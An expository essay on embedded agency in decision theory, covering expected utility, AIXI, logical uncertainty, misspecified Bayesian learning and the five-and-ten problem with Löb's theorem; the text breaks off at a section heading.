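# Embedded agency and how a bounded agent should decide

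## Expected utility and the agent inside its world

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program. The standard rule for choices under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility, which means picking the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In its textbook form, the rule suits an agent that is separate from the world it acts on and can think without using time or energy. People, animals and computers, however, are small physical parts of the world they make decisions about, and they think using time and energy they could have used to act. Embedded agency research studies what good decision-making is for such agents.

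### The expected utility rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Taking it and leaving it are the walker's options, which philosophers also call acts. Rain and no rain are the states of the world, which are outside the walker's control and affect how the choice turns out. An option and a state together determine the outcome. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but has something to carry, whether or not it rains. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains, and stays dry with free hands if it doesn't.

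Two sets of numbers complete the problem. The walker gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.4. Each outcome also has a utility, a number that measures how strongly the walker prefers it to the others. Utility need not stand for money or pleasure, and it need not be selfish. Suppose getting wet has utility 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry with free hands 10. Then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take it. In general, the expected utility of an option *A* is

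$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\, U(o)$$

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, *U*(*o*) is the utility of an outcome, and *P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) is its probability on the supposition that the agent chooses *A*.

The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, not only their order. If the three outcomes have utilities 2, 4 and 8, the walker still ranks them the same way, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Choices between gambles show how large the gaps are. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

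The umbrella problem also assumes that the states are outside the agent's control and that no state rules out any option. This is harmless when the states describe only the weather, but it is a much stronger assumption when they describe the whole world, including the brain or computer that makes the choice, because such a description already settles which option the agent takes.

### Why many accept the rule

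Much of the case for expected utility rests on representation theorems, which link the rule to simpler conditions on preference. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in 1944, for lotteries with known probabilities. They required that an agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity), that a small enough chance of a bad outcome never outweighs a gain (continuity), and that a component two lotteries share makes no difference to the choice between them (independence). An agent's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Leonard Savage extended the result in 1954 to cases where the probabilities are not given. In his framework, each option assigns an outcome to every possible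 state of the world. He showed that if an agent's preferences among these options obey certain axioms, they determine both a utility function and a single probability function that represents the agent's beliefs. For instance, someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails shows more confidence in heads.

Given the theorems, anyone who rejects expected utility maximisation must reject at least one of the axioms. The argument for transitivity is strong, because a trader who prefers *A* to *C*, *C* to *B* and *B* to *A* will pay a little money at some point in each round of swaps and end up holding what he started with. Independence is more open to doubt, since many people who seem sensible violate it when one of the options is a sure thing. Even an agent whose choices look like expected utility maximisation may not represent any probabilities or utilities internally.

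That gap matters a good deal for a bounded agent, because both theorems describe the pattern that preferences form, however the agent arrived at them, and neither includes a method for working anything out. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, the rule specifies which act to choose but not how to choose it, so a habit or an earlier plan may satisfy it without any calculation. Explicit calculation takes a lot of computation. The same textbook describes a robot with beliefs and goals about just 50 logically independent propositions. Without further assumptions, the robot needs a probability and a utility for every combination of true and false, which makes 2<sup>50</sup> combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Savage's theorem requires still more, since it covers preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an "act" that brings bliss to everyone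 in a world where a meteor has killed them all. The theorem applies to an agent whose preferences are already complete, and it offers little help to one that still has to form them.

### AIXI, an agent outside its world

The clearest example of following the rule with no limit on thinking is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, the agent sends an action to its environment, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible by some final step *m*. At the start, it does not know which environment it faces.

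AIXI deals with this ignorance by considering every environment that a computer program could generate and favouring simple ones. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives the weighting, in which a program *q* that is ℓ(*q*) bits long starts with weight 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>. An environment that takes 10 bits to write down therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. This weighting is called the Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff, and is a precise version of Occam's razor. Environments with random events need no separate treatment, because they are mixtures of deterministic ones. AIXI drops each program once its output disagrees with an observation.

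At step *k* it chooses the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. For one complete possible history, past and future, of actions *a*, observations *o* and rewards *r*, the last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce those observations and rewards in response to those actions when run on a fixed universal computer *U*. The bracket contains the reward still to come in that history. AIXI then works through the alternating sums and maxima backwards from the final step. Each sum averages over what the environment might send, and each maximum selects the best available action. This is the umbrella calculation again, with total reward as the utility, computable environments as the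 states, and whole courses of action in place of a single choice.

AIXI has, by definition, the highest possible score on one natural measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). But no computer can run AIXI, since some programs never finish and there is no general way to tell which. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore presents it as a formal definition rather than an algorithm, and calls it "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer but could never confirm that they had settled. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that computing AIXI's choices exactly, with no margin of error, may be harder than limit-computability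 implies.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes that the quantity AIXI maximises does not include the agent's own computation, even though an environment with a very short description can take enormous computation to predict. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), agents of this type typically do well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses, an assumption known as realizability. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable but AIXI is not, so they would not include a world that contained AIXI.

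### Alexei and Emmy

Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. AIXI assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy, much as a person playing a video game does not expect the game to rewire their brain. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, builds the problem around this comparison and names the player Alexei.

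Alexei plays a video game by watching a screen and pressing buttons. To him, the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and his job is to find the input with the best result. He can hold the entirety of every game he might be playing in his head, so he can only be unsure which one it is, and he may press a button to find out. Because his brain is not in the game, he never has to think about it.

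Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed inputs into, just an environment that has her in it, and what she will decide is one more fact about that environment. Only one of her possible actions will ever happen. For Alexei, "the best action" means the input that scores highest. For Emmy it is much less clear what she is comparing when she compares the action she takes with the ones she does not. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI dualistic, and they list four ways in which an embedded agent such as Emmy differs:

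- She has no fixed input and output channels. Alexei affects the game through the controller and in no other way. Emmy's world may hold a second robot that runs the same code and has had the same experiences, and then it is unclear whether her decision steers one body or two.
- She is smaller than her world. She cannot store a fully detailed model of it, so she may lack even one hypothesis that is exactly right.
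- She can reason about herself and change herself. If she finds a way to think better, she has to judge whether the improved Emmy would still pursue what she now cares about.
- She consists of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Heat or damage can alter her reasoning, and a process she starts in order to solve one problem can end up working against the rest of her.

Demski and Garrabrant stress that the differences overlap. Emmy can modify herself because she has parts, and her world has room for copies of her because it is much larger than she is.

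Alexei is also an idealisation, since a real video game player gets tired and cannot hold a whole game in mind. Emmy does not need a new theory to decide about an umbrella, because the weather does not depend on how she reasons and she loses almost nothing by treating herself as separate from it. The contrast between them matters when an agent cannot treat itself this way, but it only describes the difficulty and does not solve it. Pace and Noosphere89 write in *Embedded Agency*, an Alignment Forum reference entry with the same title as the survey, that the subject is not yet a fully formalised research agenda. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring have taken the idea literally, proposing a model in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its world. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt its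 use as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

### Bounded and embedded

Emmy's troubles may look like just a shortage of computing power, which economists and psychologists have studied for decades as bounded rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the term to Herbert Simon, who wanted to replace the all-calculating "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms have. A bounded agent is one with limited time, memory and computing power.

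A bounded agent can still stand outside its world. A chess program with thirty seconds per move is short of time, but no position on the board can change the program. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) develops a version of AIXI that a real computer can run, by replacing the mixture of all computable environments with a smaller one that is quick to calculate. This version is bounded but just as dualistic as the original. It sends out actions and receives observations and rewards, and the computer running it is not part of the problem it is solving.

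Theorists have also done the reverse, keeping unlimited computing power but dropping the separation between agent and world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines agents whose hypotheses are whole universes, each of which includes the agent. These agents predict their own actions along with their observations, and they update their beliefs exactly, which no physical machine could do. Even with unlimited computing power, such an agent still has to work out what its own choice reveals about the choices of others like it.

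*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models an agent as a process simulated within a finite portion of its environment's state, so the environment necessarily has more capacity than any agent inside it. A physically embedded agent is therefore always bounded, but a bounded agent need not be embedded. A faster computer would let Emmy consider more hypotheses in greater detail, but she would still be inside the world those hypotheses describe.

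The agent's size and her ability to predict herself undermine the expected utility rule in different ways. These two failures come first, followed by what she can do instead: set up a decision from her current beliefs, decide how long to think, correct her estimates, acquire information and divide a budget. A formal theory that joins these steps comes next, and the dispute over how much the embedded view adds to standard decision theory comes last.

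## Why the rule fails for an agent smaller than its world

Suppose Emmy has to plan a delivery round. She knows every address and how long each road takes to drive, and she wants the quickest round trip. There is no uncertainty, so following the expected utility rule means picking the quickest one. With 25 places to visit, including the depot, there are about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> round trips. A computer checking a billion of them per second would take almost ten million years.

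Real route planners rule out large groups of routes at once instead of checking every route, and they quickly find the best one for 25 places. But computer scientists know of no method for this problem, called the travelling salesman problem, that stays fast on every large case. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) lists it, along with planning in two-player competitive games, as a problem that an agent can fail to solve even when its model of the world is perfectly accurate.

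Exact learning is hard for a similar reason. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis *h* after evidence *e*:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

The denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum over every hypothesis the agent holds. A machine with 60 parts, each either working or broken, has 2<sup>60</sup> possible combinations of faults, roughly a billion billion. An agent diagnosing the machine from a panel of warning lights must, in the worst case, sum a term for each combination. If the parts fail independently and each light depends on a single part, the calculation splits into 60 small sums, one for each part. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore hold that exact Bayesian reasoning is feasible only when the environment is small or highly structured.

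In both cases the rule has a correct answer, but Emmy can't find it in time. A route one minute longer than the best would serve her almost as well, but the rule doesn't specify when to stop looking, because it doesn't account for the time she spends thinking.

### A bet on a digit of π

In some problems, a bounded agent doesn't even have a usable probability. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between a sure payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10<sup>100</sup>th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. A sensible person who can't calculate the digit would treat it like a coin toss, value the bet at 0.5, and take the 0.6.

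Standard decision theory does not allow this reasoning. The digit follows from the definition of π and the axioms of arithmetic, so an agent who is certain of those must also be certain of the digit. The probability that it is 1 must therefore be 0 or 1, not 0.5. Under the theory, the agent can only compute the digit, then take the bet if it is 1 and the sure payment if it is 0. But 10<sup>100</sup> is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and if the work grows in proportion to the digit's position, no physical computer could finish it. Oesterheld and colleagues know of no proof that rules out a shortcut, even for guessing the digit slightly better than chance. They recommend taking the 0.6 provided that no shortcut is available to the agent, and under their theory, BRIA, agents learn this from a long series of similar bets.

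Philosophers call the underlying assumption logical omniscience. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, trace it to two consequences of the probability axioms. An agent must be certain of every logical truth, and if A implies B, the agent must be at least as confident of B as of A, however hard the implication is to see.

The assumption also makes it pointless to look anything up. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) gives an example in which Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. Reading it is obviously reasonable. But if Watson's beliefs obey the axioms, he is already certain of the answer. Reading the note would then take a little effort for no gain, so the rule forbids it.

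If we drop the assumption and let agents be unsure about logic, we need another constraint to replace it. Without one, an agent could be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo show that requiring agents to respect only the obvious implications doesn't solve the problem. In a long multiplication, each line follows obviously from the one before. If confidence can never fall from one line to the next, it can't fall between the first line and the last, so the agent still has to know the product.

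Earlier repairs had similar problems. Daniel Garber restricted the agent's beliefs to the sentences relevant to the problem, but even a small language contains logical truths too complicated for anyone to recognise. Ian Hacking asked agents to avoid only the contradictions they know about. Skipper and Bjerring object that an agent could then miss any contradiction, however obvious, and still count as rational. They propose instead to model which inferences an agent can make with its limited resources. Elga and Rayo give the agent several probability functions, one for each kind of situation it may be in, so that a fact can be available for one purpose and unavailable for another. Both approaches keep some logical competence without demanding all of it, but they abandon the single, fully coherent set of probabilities that the standard rule needs.

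Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of uncertainty logical uncertainty, and they argue that it affects ordinary evidence as well as mathematics. Bayes' rule raises the probability of a hypothesis that predicted what happened. If Emmy has a theory of the atmosphere but hasn't worked out what it implies for Tuesday, she can't tell whether rain on Tuesday counts for it or against it. She also can't start with rough probabilities for mathematical statements and correct them whenever she proves something. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that updates this way has beliefs that swing wildly instead of settling on reasonable estimates.

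### When every hypothesis is false

Bayesian learning usually assumes realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. An agent as small as Emmy may have no true hypothesis, but Bayes' rule still provides a guarantee, which can be proved in two lines.

Let *w*(*h*) be the agent's initial probability for hypothesis *h*, and let *h*(*x*) be the probability that *h* gives to a sequence of observations *x*. The agent's own probability for *x* is the weighted average ξ(*x*) of what its hypotheses give. An average of this kind is at least as large as any one of its terms:

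$$\xi(x) = \sum_{h} w(h)\,h(x) \;\geq\; w(h)\,h(x)$$

Taking negative logarithms gives

$$-\log \xi(x) \;\leq\; -\log h(x) + \log \frac{1}{w(h)}$$

The quantity −log ξ(*x*) is the agent's log loss, a penalty that grows as the agent gives less probability to what happens. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is 1 bit for an event the agent thought 50% likely and 2 bits for one it thought 25% likely, and penalties add up over time. If a hypothesis starts with probability 1/1,024, the agent's total loss can exceed that hypothesis's loss by at most 10 bits, even after a million predictions. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) stresses that this bound holds for every possible sequence. The derivation assumes nothing about how the observations came about, so the bound holds even if none of the hypotheses is true.

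Demski and Garrabrant compare the hypotheses to experts. The agent gives each expert *h* a small initial trust, *w*(*h*), and trusts it more whenever it predicts better than the agent. The agent comes to trust an expert completely, and copies it, before falling more than log(1/*w*(*h*)) behind. The agent therefore predicts nearly as well as its best expert, but all of its experts may be bad.

In *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, Autzen discusses an agent who tosses a fair coin but believes that it must be biased one way or the other. In a simple numerical version, the agent has two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 75% of the time or 25% of the time, and starts by giving each a probability of one half. Each head triples the odds in favour of the heads-biased coin, and each tail divides them by three. Only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters.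 One unremarkable run might go like this:

| Tosses | Heads | Tails | Probability of heads-biased coin | Forecast of heads on next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 98.8% | 74.4% |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 28 | 32 | 1.2% | 25.6% |
| 100 | 52 | 48 | 98.8% | 74.4% |

More data doesn't help. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for heads or tails is ordinary, and it makes the agent almost certain of one false hypothesis. But because the coin is fair, the lead keeps returning to zero, and the agent never stops changing its mind. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed more generally that an agent's beliefs need not converge when its model is wrong.

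The loss guarantee still holds, so the agent is never more than 1 bit worse than either of its hypotheses. But in the long run it loses about 0.2 bits more per toss than someone who always forecasts 50%, and the total gap grows without limit. Its forecasts are also badly calibrated, since events it considers 75% likely happen half the time.

Errors like these lead to bad choices. Suppose someone offers the agent a one-dollar bet at even odds on either side of each toss, for a ten-cent fee. When the agent is confident of one bias, it expects to gain 40 cents per bet, but it loses ten cents on average. It bets on every toss except when it has seen equal numbers of heads and tails, and it never learns to stop, because neither of its hypotheses is that the coin is fair. An agent that ignored all the evidence would keep its initial forecast of 50%, which was correct, and would refuse every bet.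 Bervoets, Faure and Renou likewise find that a lone learner may benefit from departing from Bayes' rule when its candidate models may all be false.

The endless swinging depends on the two hypotheses being equally wrong. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating*, Shalizi (2009) recounts that Berk also proved that, under certain conditions, beliefs concentrate on the best available approximations to the truth. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, the agent would settle on the heads-biased hypothesis and permanently overestimate the share of heads at 75%. But when the agent's actions shape its evidence, the swinging can occur without a tie. A shop might have two wrong theories of its customers, one favouring high prices and the other low. If sales at high prices support the low-price theory and sales at low prices support the high-price one, the shop will keep switching between them.

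An agent can also predict well without understanding causes. An agent with no concept of air pressure could learn to forecast storms very well from a barometer, and then try to prevent them by holding the needle still. This is one reason the loss guarantee for predictions doesn't extend to actions. Another is that the agent can score every hypothesis's forecast against what happened, but it never sees what would have followed from actions it didn't take. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. One of these results is little more than AIXI's definition. Another, for a version of AIXI that partly randomises its actions, still requires an environment that some computer program with access to random numbers could produce.

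Wyeth and Hutter prove that a mixture of all computable hypotheses can fail to learn even a trivial environment. They study a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations and rewards. In their example, the reward always equals the action just taken, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the variant never becomes reliably confident of this pattern. Hypotheses are also weighted by how well they predict the actions, so one that predicts the rewards correctly can still lose weight. However, the proof has an adversary choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also show that a standard adjustment, rescaling the probabilities to add up to one, lets the variant learn every deterministic environment of this kind.

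### Approximating the ideal

A defender of the standard theory can reply that these problems come only from limited resources. The theory of rigid beams is useful to engineers even though no beam is perfectly rigid, and a computer with more memory and time comes closer to the ideal reasoner. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) describes how this might work for the Solomonoff prior. An agent searches for short programs that reproduce its data, stops after a fixed time and uses the best it has found. The longer it searches, the closer it gets to the ideal. Solomonoff called his uncomputable prior a "gold standard" for such systems.

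The reply works for the coin. If the agent has 100 evenly spaced hypotheses about the bias instead of two, one of them will be within about half a percentage point of the truth. Starting with equal probabilities adds at most 6.6 bits to the agent's total prediction loss, compared with using the best hypothesis from the start. For a coin that is nearly fair, the remaining error adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per toss. None of the hypotheses has to be exactly true. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a coin whose bias is a number that no program can compute. Solomonoff's method still predicts it well, because there are computable numbers arbitrarily close to the true bias.

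The reply works less well for the claim that the ideal can learn any computable pattern. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can do this. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence in which each digit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. A computer can produce this sequence, since it can run the predictor, yet the predictor never gives the correct next digit more than a 50% chance. So no computable approximation has the ability that made the ideal attractive, however much computing power it has. Neth adds that two approximations can fail to learn different patterns, so seeing the same evidence may make their predictions diverge further. By contrast, two agents using the uncomputable prior, defined in different programming languages, would almost surely come to agree.

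How much this matters depends on the environment. Putnam's sequence is constructed to defeat one particular predictor, whereas the weather is not. Sterkenburg's more practical objection is that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal for some choice of programming language, so the advice to approximate that ideal hardly narrows the choice of predictor. In his view, the advice amounts to little more than considering as many hypotheses as possible, and a designer would do better to ask which assumptions suit the problem.

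Philosophers disagree about whether an unreachable ideal can be a standard for real agents. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that a requirement no computer could meet, even in principle, is not a norm for people or machines. He also notes that under the ideal theory, a careful planner and someone who relies on horoscopes are equally irrational, because both fall short of it. Jennifer Carr defends the ideal, arguing that anyone who sets a lower standard has to decide which limitations excuse an agent. People usually excuse a poor memory but not habitual wishful thinking, and she sees no principled way to draw that line.

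Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theory can be useful even if nobody could ever run it. In their analogy, a programmer dismisses a theoretical computer scientist's abstract model as too slow, and they side with the theorist. They object that AIXI sheds light only on agents that roughly follow Bayes' rule with a roughly adequate set of hypotheses. They write that embedded agents must also solve problems that are "different in kind from that problem".

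This answer is strongest for logical uncertainty. An ideal reasoner already knows the digit of π and never needs Watson's note. Studying that reasoner more closely, or building something slightly more like it, won't show Emmy how to bet before she has done the calculation, because the ideal reasoner has no such stage to approximate.

It is much weaker for the delivery round, where a route 1% longer than the best one is plainly an approximation. The evidence is mixed for false hypotheses. The coin example shows that adding a few hypotheses can remove the problem entirely. But someone outside the agent had to notice that the fair-coin hypothesis was missing, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among hypotheses the agent already has and can't invent new ones. Demski and Garrabrant don't show that an agent with a large and sensible set of hypotheses would do badly in an ordinary environment.

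### Can a small agent contain the whole world?

A fair objection is that Emmy's size need not prevent her from having a true hypothesis, because a part can describe the whole if the whole has a short description. A program of a few lines can generate the digits of π without end. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which one simple rule sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer program, so in principle it could contain an agent that stores the rule and a simple starting pattern, and so has an exact description of a world far larger than itself. The same paper proves that an agent of finite size can't produce every possible behaviour, but such an agent can still hold a short,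 true description of its world.

Demski and Garrabrant concede that being smaller than its world doesn't by itself rule out realizability for an agent. The agent might know the true physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly.

The actual world may not be compressible enough. Most possible worlds are not, because there are far fewer short descriptions than worlds. Of all the worlds that take a given number of bits to write out in full, fewer than one in 1,024 has a description more than ten bits shorter. The real world is hardly a random pick from these, and the success of physics suggests that its laws are brief. But a full description also needs the starting conditions and the results of any truly random events. Emmy would also have to find the description, and no program can find the shortest description of arbitrary data.

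Even if Emmy found the complete rule, she would still have to work out what it implies. To learn what the grid will look like a million steps from now, an agent inside it generally has to work through every step, including the changes to its own cells, so it can't expect to finish before the grid does. Emmy would have a true hypothesis about her world but be unsure about most of its implications, just as she knows the definition of π but can't name its 10<sup>100</sup>th digit.

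## Why the rule fails for an agent that can predict itself

Suppose Emmy could work out everything that follows from a complete description of her world. She is part of that world, so she would also work out what she is about to do. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a logically omniscient agent that knows its own program can't avoid knowing its action, because the action follows from the program. Agents with ordinary abilities often know what they will do too. Someone who cares only about money and is offered a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill knows which one she will take before she reaches for it.

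This knowledge interferes with the expected utility rule. To maximise is to find

$$\arg\max_{a} f(a)$$

which is the action *a* with the highest *f*(*a*), where *f* is a function from each action to the value of its outcome. Alexei's game is a function of this kind. Emmy only ever takes one of her actions, so she has to construct the rest of the function herself, by working out what would have happened if she had done something else. Philosophers call such statements counterfactuals. The expected utility formula depends on them, because it uses the probability of each outcome on the supposition that the agent chooses a given option. But the formula doesn't specify how to suppose something that isn't going to happen.

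### Dividing zero by zero

An obvious method is to use conditional probability. To find how likely outcome *o* is if she does *A*, Emmy takes the probability that both happen and divides it by the probability of *A*. If she is certain that she won't do *A*, both numbers are zero:

$$P(o \mid A) = \frac{P(o \wedge A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

If Emmy is certain to take the ten, the expected utility of taking the five is undefined, so she can't confirm that the ten is better.

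If she is only nearly certain, and gives taking the five a probability of 0.001, the ratio exists, but the probability axioms hardly restrict it. She could divide that 0.001 in any way between "I take the five and get five dollars" and "I take the five and the building collapses". The conditional probability of a collapse could be anything from 0 to 1, and her overall forecast for the day would barely change.

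In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) model an agent inside its environment. The agent follows a fixed policy that determines every action, but they require the model it plans with to give every action a probability above zero. They acknowledge that the model and the agent therefore disagree.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by logical proof doesn't have to divide anything, but it can make a stranger mistake. Demski and Garrabrant demonstrate it with two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. The universe program, *U*, returns whatever the agent program returns, so taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10. The agent program, *A*, does the following:

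1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if *A* returns 5, then *U* returns *x*, and if *A* returns 10, then *U* returns *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

If the search is long enough, it succeeds and *A* returns 5, even though 10 is the better choice.

The explanation uses two facts about logic. In formal logic, "if *P*, then *Q*" is false only when *P* is true and *Q* is false, so it counts as true whenever *P* is false. "If Paris is in Spain, then the moon is made of cheese" is true in this sense. The other fact is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. With □*P* standing for "*P* is provable", Löb's theorem is

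$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *P* is provable in this system, then *P* is true" can also prove *P* itself. This is surprising because anyone who trusts the system would accept that implication for every statement *P*. A consistent system can prove the implication only for the statements it can prove anyway.

Now let *P* be the sentence "if *A* returns 5, then *U* returns 5, and if *A* returns 10, then *U* returns 0". The argument runs as follows:

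1. Assume that *P* is provable.
2. *A* searches long enough to find a proof that 5 leads to 5 and 10 leads to 0. Because 5 is greater than 0, *A* returns 5.
3. *U* then returns 5 too, so the first half of *P* is true. The second half is also true, because *A* doesn't return 10.
4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
5. This reasoning relies only on the code of the two programs, so the proof system that *A* uses can reproduce it. The system can therefore prove □*P* → *P*.
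6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *P*.
7. *A* finds the proof and returns 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though every sentence in it is true. The mistake is to read "if *A* returns 10, then *U* returns 0" as a prediction of what *A* would get by taking the ten, when the sentence is true only because *A* doesn't take it. "If *A* returns 10, then *U* returns 10" is also true, but *A* changes its choice only if it finds a proof that favours the five. More experience won't help, because *A* never takes the ten and so never sees what it is worth.

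Demski and Garrabrant concede that the example may seem rigged, because the programmer made 10 the default and 5 the response to a proof. They therefore consider a fairer agent, which acts on the first proof it finds about the payoffs. If it looks for short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the correct payoffs are very easy to prove. But if someone rewrites *U* to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious proof first. Its choice now depends on how hard the universe is to analyse, even though the payoffs are the same.

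Löb's theorem causes trouble beyond this example. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the theorem follows from three common assumptions about an ideal reasoner that can form sentences about its own beliefs. The reasoner believes every theorem of its logic, believes the consequences of its beliefs, and believes that it has each belief it has. Many logics of knowledge add that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows this about itself. Such an agent satisfies Löb's condition for every sentence, so it would have to know every sentence, including "1 = 2". The paper finds that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on logics with this defect, and it proposes two logics that avoid it.

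This doesn't mean that people or machines are likely to pick the smaller bill. Someone who knows she will take the ten may have absurd ideas about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the five", but they do no harm because she takes the ten anyway. Demski and Garrabrant worry that a formal agent can have equally absurd ideas about the ten and take the five because of them. They use the example to show that we lack an account of how people evaluate actions they won't take, even when they know everything about the situation and only have to pick the larger amount.

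### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

The agent in the five-and-ten problem chooses badly, but its beliefs are consistent. In another problem, which Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a logically omniscient agent can't both follow the rule and have consistent beliefs. The agent chooses between a sure payment of 1/2 and a gamble. The gamble pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure payment when run on this same problem, and 0 otherwise.

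An omniscient agent whose program involves no chance knows what the program will choose, so it also knows what the gamble is worth. There are two possibilities:

| What the agent knows it will choose | Sure payment | Gamble | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payment | 1/2 | 1 | Gamble |
| Gamble | 1/2 | 0 | Sure payment |

In either case, the rule requires the opposite of what the agent knows it will do. So no deterministic agent can know all the logical facts and always choose the more valuable option. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the contradiction comes from assuming that the agent already has complete knowledge.

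The agent could satisfy the rule by tossing a coin that the other run of its program can't foresee. If it chose each option with probability 1/2, the gamble would pay 1 with probability 1/2, so both options would be worth 1/2 and the rule would allow either. On average, it would earn no more than if it always took the sure payment.

The problem is easy for an agent that learns from its results. The gamble pays only those who refuse it, so the agent gets 0 whenever it gambles and 1/2 whenever it takes the sure payment. Oesterheld and colleagues show that their own kind of agent, BRIA, learns to take the sure payment. They admit that the offer is extreme and unrealistic but argue that ordinary games have the same elements. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each player tries to predict the other and to make the other's prediction wrong.

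### A little doubt about oneself

Real agents are never quite certain what they will do. A robot may know its program but not the state of its hardware, so it should give every action some probability. This removes the 0/0, but Demski and Garrabrant reply that the resulting estimates can still be absurd. If an agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can mislead it within that 95%.

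They also describe an agent, Emmy, that almost always takes the left path, even though the right path is shorter. She can imagine herself going right only if a cosmic ray damages her circuits. When she conditions on going right, she therefore also conditions on being damaged, and a damaged robot might walk into a river. The right path looks terrible, so she goes left. Because she goes right only when damaged, she never gets a reason to change her estimate. Her probabilities are well defined and may be accurate, but they describe how a broken Emmy would fare on the right path, and she needs to know how a working Emmy would fare there.

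### Forced random action

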